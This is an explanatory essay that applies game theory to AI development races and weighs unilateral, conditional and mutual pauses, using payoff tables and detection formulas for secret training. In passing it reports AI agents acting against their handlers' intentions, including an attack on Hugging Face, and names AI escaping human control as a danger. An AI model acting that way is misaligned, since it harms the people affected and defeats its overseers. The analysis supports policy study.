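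Alexander's main argument, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that Plan A is better but will probably fail, so much of the hope for a good outcome lies in Plan C. Plan A benefits from public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C benefits from companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. If those companies stop and those staff leave, the world depends entirely on Plan A. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts that a few more resignations or a little more pressure would harm Plan C.

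Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, such a pause would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and Plan C would otherwise succeed 70 percent of the time. The chance of a good outcome is then 10 + (0.9 × 70) = 73 percent. Now suppose the careful companies stop, and the chance of success without a global pause falls from 70 to 60 percent. To keep the total at 73 percent, their example would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 32.5 percent, which is a lot to expect from a gesture.

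The answer changes if Plan C was never likely to work. If it would succeed only 10 percent of the time, and stopping cut this to 5 percent, the chance of a global pause would need to rise only from 10 to about 15 percent to make up for the loss. Alexander, an optimist by the standards of this debate, puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90 percent chance of working, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that he found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Much of the dispute over SURA is therefore about how hard alignment is, which an analysis of rivals' incentives can't settle.

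Alexander assumes that other companies would keep racing, but his argument does not require them to race harder because the careful ones stopped. It comes from neither Chicken nor the Prisoner's Dilemma, and his analogies have the same structure. In a reply to Buterin that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that he would most prefer a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and next a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he says, it does not follow that the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Nor would he ask Democratic candidates to withdraw partway through a race because politics is vicious, or honest people to leave Twitter to the dishonest.

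In each case, the people who withdraw let someone worse win. But most of these contests have no equivalent of the collision in a game of chicken. Two candidates who both campaign to the end do not usually destroy the country, so a candidate who withdraws gives up the seat without making anyone safer. An AI developer that withdraws may also remove one possible cause of a catastrophe. The nuclear analogy comes closest to including this shared danger, although a country can own warheads for decades without using them. Pace's own analogies do include the danger. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterward.

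### If the careful developers stop

The argument about who is left depends on a belief that care makes a large difference to the outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states this belief firmly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Since a sizable number of organizations can build powerful AI, he says, how they build it "matters enormously". If he is right, it also matters who they are, and when a careful developer leaves the race, the average level of care among those remaining falls.

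A developer near the front may also influence the others. Amodei says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. CA23's long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A company might lose much of this influence if it stopped entirely, but much less if it only slowed down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that even Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

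This argument does not depend on the race being a game of Chicken. It would be just as good if the least careful developer were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and stronger if that developer were in Deadlock because it considered the dangers negligible. Such a developer is unlikely to stop for any reason and may be the worst one to leave in front.

The case for staying in the race assumes that doing so does not make everyone more reckless. Suppose a careless developer racing alone would cause a catastrophe with probability 30 percent. Now suppose a careful developer also races, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk is 10 percent if the careful one wins and still 30 percent if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 20 percent, so the careful developer makes the world safer by racing. But if competition makes both of them cut corners, and the two figures rise to 25 and 45 percent,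 the overall risk is 35 percent. The careful developer would then have done better to leave, even though it is still much safer than its rival.

Nobody knows the real figures, and developers are poor judges of them. Every company that uses this argument believes some other company is less careful, so if they all use it, at least one is mistaken.

The argument also applies only to a developer whose absence would change who leads or how the leaders behave. A company in fifth place with little influence could stop without putting anyone worse in front. It is less clear whether the argument applies to an individual employee. Someone who quits a safety team may weaken a careful company, but may also alarm the public and the government, and Plan A depends partly on that alarm.

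This argument applies to companies that hold back alone, not to a rule that binds everybody. Amodei thinks voluntary steps by single companies are not enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants safety requirements in federal law because only a law would ensure wide compliance. A law that slowed all companies would not let careless ones get ahead of careful ones, at least within one country.

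### Saving the lead for the critical point

A developer that is ahead can pause for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken. If it leads by six months and pauses for two, it has four left. The argument for keeping a lead is that those two months would have been more useful later, because researchers can study a dangerous system better once something close to it exists, and AI systems may by then be able to do much of the safety research themselves. According to Mowshowitz, the hope behind Plan C is that ordinary stopgap methods hold long enough for AI to take over the work on alignment. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that if America had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

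The argument can be put as a simple test. Let m be the value of a month of safety work at the critical point, measured in months of safety work now. Let v be the probability that a month of lead saved today still exists when that point arrives, and u the probability that the developer really does spend it on safety. If a month not spent on safety has no safety value, saving it is better when

m × v × u > 1.

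Suppose that late work is worth four times as much as early work (m = 4) and that half of the saved lead survives (v = 1/2). If the developer is 75 percent likely to spend the time as promised, the product of the three numbers is 1.5 and it should wait. If the likelihood is only one third, the product is about 0.67 and it should pause now, while it is still willing to. The case for keeping a lead requires a rival that is behind but still advancing, a lead that lasts, and a leader that stops when the time comes. Like the case about who is left, it does not require the race to be a game of Chicken, because the rival's payoffs do not appear in this test.

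The evidence suggests that leads do not last long. The exchange between Alexander and Habryka was based on a lead of 6 to 12 months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical Tech Trenches article on Anthropic's slowdown, reports that Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". CA23 thinks Anthropic may reach the critical point with a usable lead of less than a month. A developer can also lose its lead before choosing to use it, because a rival may copy an idea, steal a model or work faster. If v is low, holding on to a lead is less prudent than it looks.

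The Mythos delay suggests that u is above zero, since by Amodei's account Anthropic gave up time it could have used to stay ahead. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are doing the same. But Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or can verify the new one. These sacrifices were also early and fairly small. Plan C requires a much larger one, when the developer may believe it is weeks away from the most valuable technology ever built.

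At that moment, a promise to pause will be harder to keep. In the running example of Chicken, a developer gains T − R = 1 by racing when its rival holds back. If sole possession of a superintelligence raised T from 3 to 50, the gain would be 48. A penalty large enough to make a company keep its promise today might then be far too small. Anthropic has already warned investors, in the prospectus for its listing, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The leader would also have to recognize the critical point before passing it and know how far behind its rivals were, who would have strong reason to hide their progress.

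If several careful companies are near the front, they have to stop together. Their joint lead is the time it would take the first company outside the group to catch up. Suppose two companies are level, a third is a month behind and a fourth is a year behind. The first two can pause for a month, or for a year if the third joins them. So Plan C works much better if its members are not too selective about which companies they count as careful. The more companies they bring in, the closer it comes to Plan A.

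Each of those companies would also face the choice between T and R in dealing with the others. In a game of Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma, each will be tempted to carry on alone while the others stop, and a year of racing to widen the lead is unlikely to have made them more trusting. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. Plan C doesn't require any particular payoffs between the careful companies and the careless ones, but it does require either Stag Hunt payoffs among the careful companies or an agreement they can enforce.

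## The case that a developer should stop even if rivals do not

Under Plan C, the careful companies would race now and stop later. Its critics want a developer that fears a catastrophe to stop now, even if it expects every rival to carry on. Some think this is a moral duty, and others think a stop would achieve more than its opponents think. The game of Chicken also gives a reason to stop that does not depend on morality or on hope that the rival will change.

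### Yielding to a rival that will not yield

In a game of Chicken, a developer that knows its rival will race should hold back, because it gets 1 by holding back and −6 by racing. Holding back is a concession, since the rival gets 3, but racing would leave the developer seven points worse off. The developer does not need to be certain, because holding back is better whenever the chance that the rival races is above 1/8, the figure from the mixed equilibrium. The claim that rivals will never stop is therefore an argument for stopping if the game is Chicken, and an argument for racing only if it is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, where a developer facing a racing rival gets −6 by racing and −7 by holding back.

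If rivals know that a developer always gives way, they have a strong reason to commit themselves first, as Kokotajlo's "bullies" do. A driver who will meet the same opponent every week might accept some risk of a crash to avoid a reputation for yielding. That reputation matters less in a race that may happen only once.

Whether S is above P depends largely on how much danger a second racer adds. Call the probability of catastrophe if only one developer races the lone-race risk, and the probability if two race the joint-race risk. In the last section's example, the lone-race risk was 30 percent. A careful second developer, with an even chance of winning and 20 points safer if it won, took 10 points off that, while competition put some back on. In general,

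joint-race risk = lone-race risk − (w × d) + x,

where w is the chance that the careful developer finishes first, d is how many percentage points safer its victory would be than its rival's, and x is the number of points that competition adds. Stopping makes the world safer if x is larger than w × d, which is 10 points in the example. For a company with only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the threshold falls to 2 points.

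Much of the dispute is about this comparison. People who want a developer to stop tend to think x is large, because racers make each other reckless, while their opponents think d is large, because the developers left in the race would be the careless ones.

The formula assumes two developers. If one of five leaves the race, the other four still compete with each other, so its exit may reduce x only slightly. Payoffs also depend on who wins. For a developer that fears its rival's victory for political reasons, S may be below P even if its exit would make a catastrophe less likely.

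### Do rivals race because someone is chasing them?

If rivals race partly because others do, a developer that stops may slow them down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) defend a version of this claim in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that at least matches the best humans in every intellectual field) is against even the likely winner's interests. They have mainly states in mind, and by "racing" they mean making speed the main consideration in decisions about AI, so a state could stop racing and still develop AI slowly.

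They object to the common view that the rivalry is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They start with payoffs that fit that view and revise them in three steps. They intend their figures only to rank the outcomes, and the table translates these figures into the letters used here.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
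| Count the dangers of a joint race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border with the Stag Hunt |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

P falls because a joint race brings several dangers. AI systems might escape human control, whoever controls them might misuse them, or a country losing the race might start a war to stop its rival from winning. Alignment research addresses only the first of these dangers. The others need laws and treaties, which take time to make no matter how fast the technology moves.

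T falls because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A slightly better AI system might give only a slight military advantage, and the country behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. R rises in the last step because countries that cooperate could share safety research, check each other's compliance and punish cheating.

In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, and better if the rival races. Only the last step, which adds the gains from cooperation, gives a player a positive reason to hold back. Even then, with the figures in the last row, a player should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that its rival will too. (If that chance is h, holding back brings 5h on average and racing brings 1 + 2h.) This is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but a weaker one for stopping alone.

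The paper's reasoning may support a stronger case for restraint than its final table does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a note that losing would be much less frightening if the winner couldn't dominate the loser. In that case S (the payoff for holding back alone) should rise as T (the payoff for racing alone) falls, but they leave S at 0. In another note they say that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which would push P (the payoff when both race) down further. Either change could put S above P. The table's last row would then describe Harmony, in which a country should hold back whatever its rival does.

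They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race. They think this certainty is unrealistic because a country that races helps persuade its rival that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is impossible, so the belief that the other side will race can be self-fulfilling. In 2025 they saw no real race between governments yet, because states were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. However, they do not measure how strongly one side's racing affects the other's, and companies were already competing hard for customers and staff.

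A country that restrains its own AI development can also act to stop rivals that do not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening cyberattacks, sabotage or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers. They are unsure whether this is wise, given the risk of escalation. A company could not use this strategy.

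Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If two companies both believe this, neither can let the other lead. The comment is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place.

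A leader may speed up its rivals even if they pay no attention to its intentions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and learn from published or stolen research. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work in these ways. It concludes that limits on American developers' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

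This conclusion is more encouraging for a country considering restraint than for a single company, because if Anthropic stopped by itself, Chinese developers could still follow OpenAI and Google. It also applies to a slowdown, not a permanent stop. If all American companies stopped for good, Chinese developers would have nobody to follow but would still eventually overtake them.

### The public and governments

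A government might also respond to a stop, and it can change the payoffs of every developer under its authority. In this reference's examples of Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a developer never gains more than one point by racing instead of holding back. A penalty on racing of slightly more than one point would turn all three games into Harmony. The penalty would have to be much larger if victory were worth as much as some developers hope, but a legislature can impose larger penalties than companies usually impose on themselves.

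There may already be an audience for such a law. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, and that politicians in both parties are worried. Yet no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals would use every week of delay to win over its customers, investors and researchers. Stopping despite those losses could make a company's warnings about AI more believable. Buterin observes that when people predict that AI may soon destroy the world but keep building it at full speed, others naturally wonder whether they belong to a death cult.

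No leading company has stopped for good, so the nearest evidence comes from individuals who quit. In October 2026, Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade" in *AI #189*, in which people who had kept their fears to themselves voiced them once others did. Within about a week he noted another resignation, a day of testimony in New York City and an article in New York Magazine. In his reply to Alexander, he said it seems obvious that resignations help raise awareness, though people can reasonably argue about how much.

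The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the events around them. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* links the surge of alarm in September to incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their handlers had not intended, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It also says that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. By November, then, the warnings had attracted a lot of attention but had not produced the kind of law that would change the game between developers.

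They had also provoked a backlash. According to Mowshowitz, opponents of the safety movement attacked anyone associated with it, especially effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks the opponents wanted to polarize the issue. If they succeeded, they could destroy the cross-party agreement that makes a law seem possible.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that too much AI regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, in response to people who fear both AI and what an alarmed public might demand. She expects that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI by accident, and thinks there is little risk that a society that stopped developing AI would take an extremely long time to restart. Her argument is more persuasive for laws that cover everyone than for a single company stopping.

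The less a developer's presence in the race reduces the risk, the smaller the political effect needed to justify stopping. Suppose, as in the last section, that there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause that would remove the danger. If the developer's exit would raise the risk without a pause from 25 to 30 percent, its example has to raise the chance of a pause to 25 percent to offset this. If its exit would raise that risk only from 29 to 30 percent, a 13 percent chance of a pause is enough.

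### "Someone else will build it"

Some critics think these calculations start in the wrong place. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should presumably stop, and preferably tell everyone else to stop too. Anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason". He does not accept the excuse that someone else would build it anyway, because it would justify almost any wrongdoing.

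A developer can be right that its own exit would change nothing and still have a bad excuse for continuing. If any one of three companies would create the same danger by itself, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not help. But if that excuses each of them, nobody is responsible for a danger that would not exist if all three stopped. Anyone who holds a company responsible for what it does, as well as for the difference it makes, will blame all three. Mowshowitz, however, distinguishes building a dangerous AI system from using one, and he is appalled by the suggestion that an ordinary user's small contribution to the industry is the same sort of act.

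The strongest reply is that a company may avoid doing wrong itself and still leave the world in more danger. In the example that leaves out the effects of competition, the careful developer's exit raises the risk from 20 to 30 percent. If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly eight billion people, those 10 percentage points amount to 800 million deaths on average. A strict deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, might still refuse to build the system. Mowshowitz says that racing seems "rather deontologically evil", but that he is not a deontologist and that costs and benefits must count at some point. His rule therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, but does not forbid building outright.

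He concedes to Alexander that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee followed SURA, but thinks reasonable versions of SURA might even help the plan.

Part of Mowshowitz's case is that a careful developer's victory may be worth less than it seems. Even if researchers learn how to align AI systems, he says, companies might fail to apply the methods properly, or people might use the resulting systems in ways that still lead to ruin. Each of these doubts reduces d in the formula. If the risk were 90 percent after a careless company's victory and 85 percent after a careful one's, an even chance of winning would lower the total risk by only 2.5 percentage points, and competition could easily add more than that. Mowshowitz respects the people who hold such views but is not fully convinced.

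Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two more reasons why a careful company may get little safety from its care while it races. Many safety methods work by detecting that a system is too dangerous to develop further or release, which helps only if the developer can stop. Racing also leaves less time for research on each generation of systems. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long before the next generation arrives.

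Amodei accepts a version of the duty to stop. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Amodei and Mowshowitz therefore agree that a company should not knowingly build a system that nobody can make safe. They disagree about how confident the company must be that it can make the system safe. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the risk will become very small only after a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He still doesn't want America to stop unconditionally, and thinks it should resume development slowly if China proves determined to race.

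### If every side thinks it is the good one

Buterin objects to the reasoning that allows a careful company to race. He cites one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which distinguishes symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. The essay calls violence symmetric because it works equally well for good people and bad ones, and logical argument asymmetric because, in good conditions, it favors whoever is right. Being right gives no advantage to someone who relies on symmetric weapons, so if the just side wins with them, it wins by luck.

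By this standard, a race to build powerful AI looks symmetric, since a larger data center is as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one. Buterin compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he considers openly domineering. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful but says both plans make the same argument, that "we" are good and powerful AI is dangerous, so we must get it first.

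Buterin is concerned with conflicts in which both sides sincerely believe they are right and make real sacrifices for that belief. He does not accuse Alexander of selfishness. If most conflicts are like this, a rule that permits the good side to race in effect permits every side to race, since each believes it is the good one. He prefers the principle behind the golden rule, of treating others in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

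In a two-by-two game, this principle compares only the outcomes in which both players follow the same rule. If both race because each thinks it is the better developer, both get P. If both hold back, both get R. Since R is higher than P in all four games, the principle always favors holding back. But because it compares only these outcomes, it can't show what happens when the other side ignores it. In Chicken, that side races and gets 3. Alexander's reply to Buterin is about this situation, in which a developer has tried and failed to reach a bargain.

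Buterin's argument is more useful as a warning about overconfidence. Suppose a developer is 75 percent sure that its victory would be 20 points safer than its rival's, and sees a 25 percent chance that it would be 20 points more dangerous. On average, its victory would then be 10 points safer. If it has an even chance of winning, it should stop if competition adds more than 5 points of risk, compared with 10 if it were certain of being safer. If it is at most 50 percent sure, its victory would be no safer on average, and any added risk from competition is a reason to stop. Outside evaluators who compared the companies' safety practices could give it better grounds for confidence than its own assessment.

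EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin also fears Plan C could spread mistrust among the safety-focused developers meant to carry it out. He would rather see more work on defenses against AI's dangers and wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that left the race could help with the defenses whether or not its rivals stopped. But releasing more open-weight models might speed up rivals by giving them more to copy.

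## The case for holding back on condition that rivals follow

A developer could make its restraint depend on what its rivals do next, unlike in the positions covered so far. It could stop and announce that it will start again unless its rivals also stop by a certain date. Irving had this option in mind when he objected that Alexander attacked only the weakest kind of pause. In a more cautious version, the developer only promises to stop once everyone else agrees to. Both conditions are meant to protect the developer from being the only one to hold back.

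### What the condition does to the rival

If a developer pauses unconditionally, its rival chooses between T, the payoff for racing alone, and R, the payoff when both hold back. If the pause is conditional, the rival can race alone only until the deadline, after which both developers race and it gets P, the payoff when both race. If the deadline is short, the rival is in effect choosing between P and R. In the running example of Chicken, racing now brings the rival −6 instead of 3, while holding back still brings 2.

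R is higher than P in all four games, so a rival that believes the condition should hold back in each. The last column of the table shows the payoffs to the developer that paused, if the rival races anyway, from starting again and from staying stopped.

| Game | Rival's reply to an unconditional pause | Rival's reply to a conditional pause it believes | Developer's payoff against a racing rival: resuming / staying stopped |
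|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Race | Hold back | −6 / 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Hold back | −6 / −7 |
| Stag Hunt | Hold back | Hold back | −6 / −7 |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back | −6 / 1 |

The condition makes the most difference in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rival would exploit an unconditional pause. It also limits the loss if the rival doesn't follow. Suppose both developers in the Prisoner's Dilemma would otherwise race, and one stops for the first tenth of the period to see whether the other follows. If the rival keeps racing, the developer resumes and averages −6.1 instead of −6. If the rival stops at the deadline, the developer averages 1.1. The pause therefore raises the developer's expected payoff if the rival is more than about 1.4 percent likely to follow. When a joint race is less disastrous (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), the threshold is 11 percent.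 Neither figure accounts for lasting damage, such as customers who do not come back.

A rival in Deadlock prefers a joint race to joint restraint, so no conditional offer of restraint will work on it. Amodei has not made clear whether he has that preference. He gives three reasons for calling a pause undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. If every country paused, the first reason would disappear but the other two would remain. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes he would not. This amounts to asking whether Amodei's payoff from joint restraint (R) is higher than his payoff from a joint race (P).

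### Would the developer really start again?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a developer that has paused does better to resume if its rival is still racing at the deadline. The rival can work this out, so the developer hardly needs to announce that it will resume. In Chicken, the developer does better to stay paused, and a rival that knows this can ignore the deadline.

The developer's reasons for pausing make its threat to resume harder to believe. If it paused because it thinks a race could kill everyone, it is threatening to join that race. Rivals will doubt the threat more if the developer explains its reasons convincingly.

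A rival does not have to be sure that the developer would resume racing. If the rival thinks the developer will resume with probability c, its expected payoff is 3 − 9c from racing and 2 from holding back, so it should hold back if c is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. But if the rival knows that the developer has Chicken payoffs and nothing else at stake, it has no reason to put c above zero.

As with a promise to race, the threat is therefore credible only if the penalty for not carrying it out exceeds S − P, which is 7 in the running example. A developer that expects to negotiate many more pauses might resume to protect its reputation, because a rival that had once ignored its threat without consequence would do so again. It could also leave the decision to people who fear a joint race less than it does. Investors who think the danger is small might have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and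 if they can replace managers who refuse to resume, rivals have some reason to expect a restart. An ordinary company with impatient shareholders may already be in this position without having planned it.

If the threat fails and the developer stays stopped anyway, it gets 1, the same as from an unconditional pause. In Chicken, adding a condition therefore leaves the developer no worse off unless it feels obliged, or has bound itself, to carry out a failed threat. If it carries out the threat, both developers race and get −6.

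### How soon would anyone notice?

A rival may also claim to have stopped but continue in secret. Anthropic raised this problem in a June 2026 report on AI systems that build their successors. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, quotes the company's warning that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic also thought the incentive to cheat quietly was enormous, since whoever continued while others paused might take the lead.

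Slow detection gives a cheat more time to race alone. Suppose the rival's racing goes unnoticed for a share d of the period, and the developer resumes as soon as it finds out. If payoffs build up evenly over time, the rival gets T for the share d and P for the rest. It does better by holding back when

dT + (1 − d)P < R, or d < (R − P) / (T − P).

In the running example of Chicken, d must be below 8/9. During a two-year pause, a cheat could go unnoticed for up to 21 months and still gain nothing overall. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the limit is 1/2, or 12 months. (The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table above has the same T, R and P as Chicken, so its limit is also 8/9.)

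A low P deters cheating but also makes resuming less attractive to the developer. With T, R and S held at 3, 2 and 0, a P of 1 makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The limit is 1/2, and the developer gains a point by resuming against a racing rival. If P is −1, the game is Chicken and the limit rises to 3/4, but the developer loses a point by resuming. Detection can therefore be slower in Chicken, because a cheat has more to lose if the developer resumes, but the cheat also has more reason to doubt that the developer will.

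If the rival thinks the developer will resume with probability c after discovering the cheating, it should hold back when

c × (1 − d) > (T − R) / (T − P).

In the running example of Chicken, the right-hand side is 1/9. When cheating would go unnoticed for half of the period, the rival should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 22 percent chance that the developer would resume after noticing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with P = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2. Deterring cheating that goes unnoticed for a quarter of the period then requires a 67 percent chance that the developer would resume. If the cheating goes unnoticed for half of the period, even a certain response will not deter it.

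This calculation is only an illustration, and its weakest assumption is that payoffs build up evenly. A few months of secret work might give a cheating rival a lead that lasts long after it is caught. If that raised T from 3 to 50, the figure used earlier for sole possession of a superintelligence, the limit in Chicken would fall from 8/9 to 1/7. In a two-year pause, the developer would have to notice the cheating within about three and a half months.

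How long secret training would go unnoticed depends on its scale. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who took part in the "hardwired pause" study say they think a small model training on a single computer might never be detected. Training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra, however, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone doing so secretly would have to persuade the world that the chips were doing something else, such as running existing models for customers. The researchers add that how long a pause could work depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If training needs fewer chips, cheating should become easier to hide.

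### Pausing first and waiting for an answer

Irving's plan begins with a single leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announcing that it has stopped research on new capabilities. It may stop only its largest training runs, or also smaller experiments meant to make models more capable. If its pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training. Irving thinks this pause is much easier to start than one that many companies must design together, because the company needs nobody's agreement and defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects. The company would say that it wants to work with others to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their own work.

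He would also have the company move its capability researchers to alignment or products instead of firing them. Keeping them makes the threat to resume more believable, because the company would need them to carry it out. Work on products might also bring in revenue during the pause and so raise S, the payoff for holding back alone. A higher S would make the pause easier to bear, but if S rose above P, the company would no longer have a reason to resume.

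The narrow pause, which stops only a company's largest training runs, is easier for rivals to verify because they are more likely to notice a huge run than a few small experiments. But it still lets the company make progress by other means. The broad pause gives up more, though outsiders would have to take much of it on trust.

Irving argues that a company would not necessarily agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an ordinary one just because the condition gives it a way out. A company that accepts a condition must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

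Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rival has followed a pause. UA.News reports that the company continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. If OpenAI had already paused on condition that Anthropic followed, some of its staff could say that Anthropic had stopped its most important run, and others that it was still working on better models. Both would be right, and the word "pause" would not settle whether OpenAI should resume. A conditional pause is therefore more useful if the company says in advance what rivals must do to count as following it, and by when.

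The AI Futures Project has a similar plan for countries. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If talks fail and the United States has to resume, he wants it to try to slow China by other means. The US government would presumably have to decide when talks had failed and how determined China was, which would be at least as hard as judging a company's six-week delay.

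Resuming slowly would make the threat easier to believe, because a slow joint race is less dangerous than a fast one and so raises P. But it would also give China less to fear from a breakdown. In the detection formula, a higher P means cheating becomes worthwhile after going unnoticed for a smaller share of the period.

### Promising to stop if everyone else does

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, the campaign group StopTheRace.ai planned to protest outside the offices of major AI companies on 21 March 2026 and ask them to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. This asks less of each company than stopping unilaterally, because no company would have to stop if even one refused.

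Google DeepMind was not a target because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already informally accepted the idea of a conditional pause. In a clip played by the podcast host Liron Shapira, a Bloomberg interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he replied, adding that a slightly slower pace might help society get things right but would require coordination, which was hard.

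The protesters had wanted a stronger statement. Hassabis said what he would advocate but did not say what his company would do, and the question assumed that governments had agreed as well. He did not say who would judge whether they had. Shapira also doubts that he was speaking for the whole company, because in July one of its policy leads publicly mocked people who call for a pause. Still, the answer suggests that Hassabis prefers mutual restraint to a joint race. If he meant it, at least one leading chief executive does not have Deadlock preferences.

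A developer can safely promise to hold back if its rivals do, because it never has to hold back alone. For the same reason, it can easily make the promise without meaning it. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down if every rival did, Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Even if ten rivals were each 90 percent likely to agree, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would agree is only 35 percent. Companies could improve the odds by requiring agreement only from rivals that might catch up during the pause.

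The wording of these promises matters too. If each company promises to stop once the others have agreed to stop, the pause starts once they have all promised. But if each promises to stop only once the others have actually stopped, none has to stop first, so they can all keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises.

In Chicken, the promise also fails to restrain rivals, because the developer gives up T by agreeing not to race if they stop, but does not say what it will do if they continue. A rival that knows the developer's payoffs will expect it to yield, and will race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the omission does no harm, because the developer would race against a racing rival anyway, so the rival is choosing between mutual restraint (R) and mutual racing (P).

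The "stop and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter makes restraint depend on a rival's success rather than on a rival's restraint. Shapira loosely describes it as a commitment to work with another project if that project is close to building AGI, more or less merging the two efforts. Since the charter is OpenAI's own document, the company would presumably decide whether a rival was close enough. The rival would not have to stop or slow down, and it could refuse the help and still benefit from OpenAI's withdrawal.

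In a game of Chicken, a promise to yield to whoever gets ahead gives rivals a reason to try to get ahead. It also removes the worst outcome, a reckless sprint between two developers near the finish, and the side that yields might get more from a joint project than from losing outright. Two companies that had both made this promise could still end up in that sprint if each believed it was ahead.

### Agreeing on a pace

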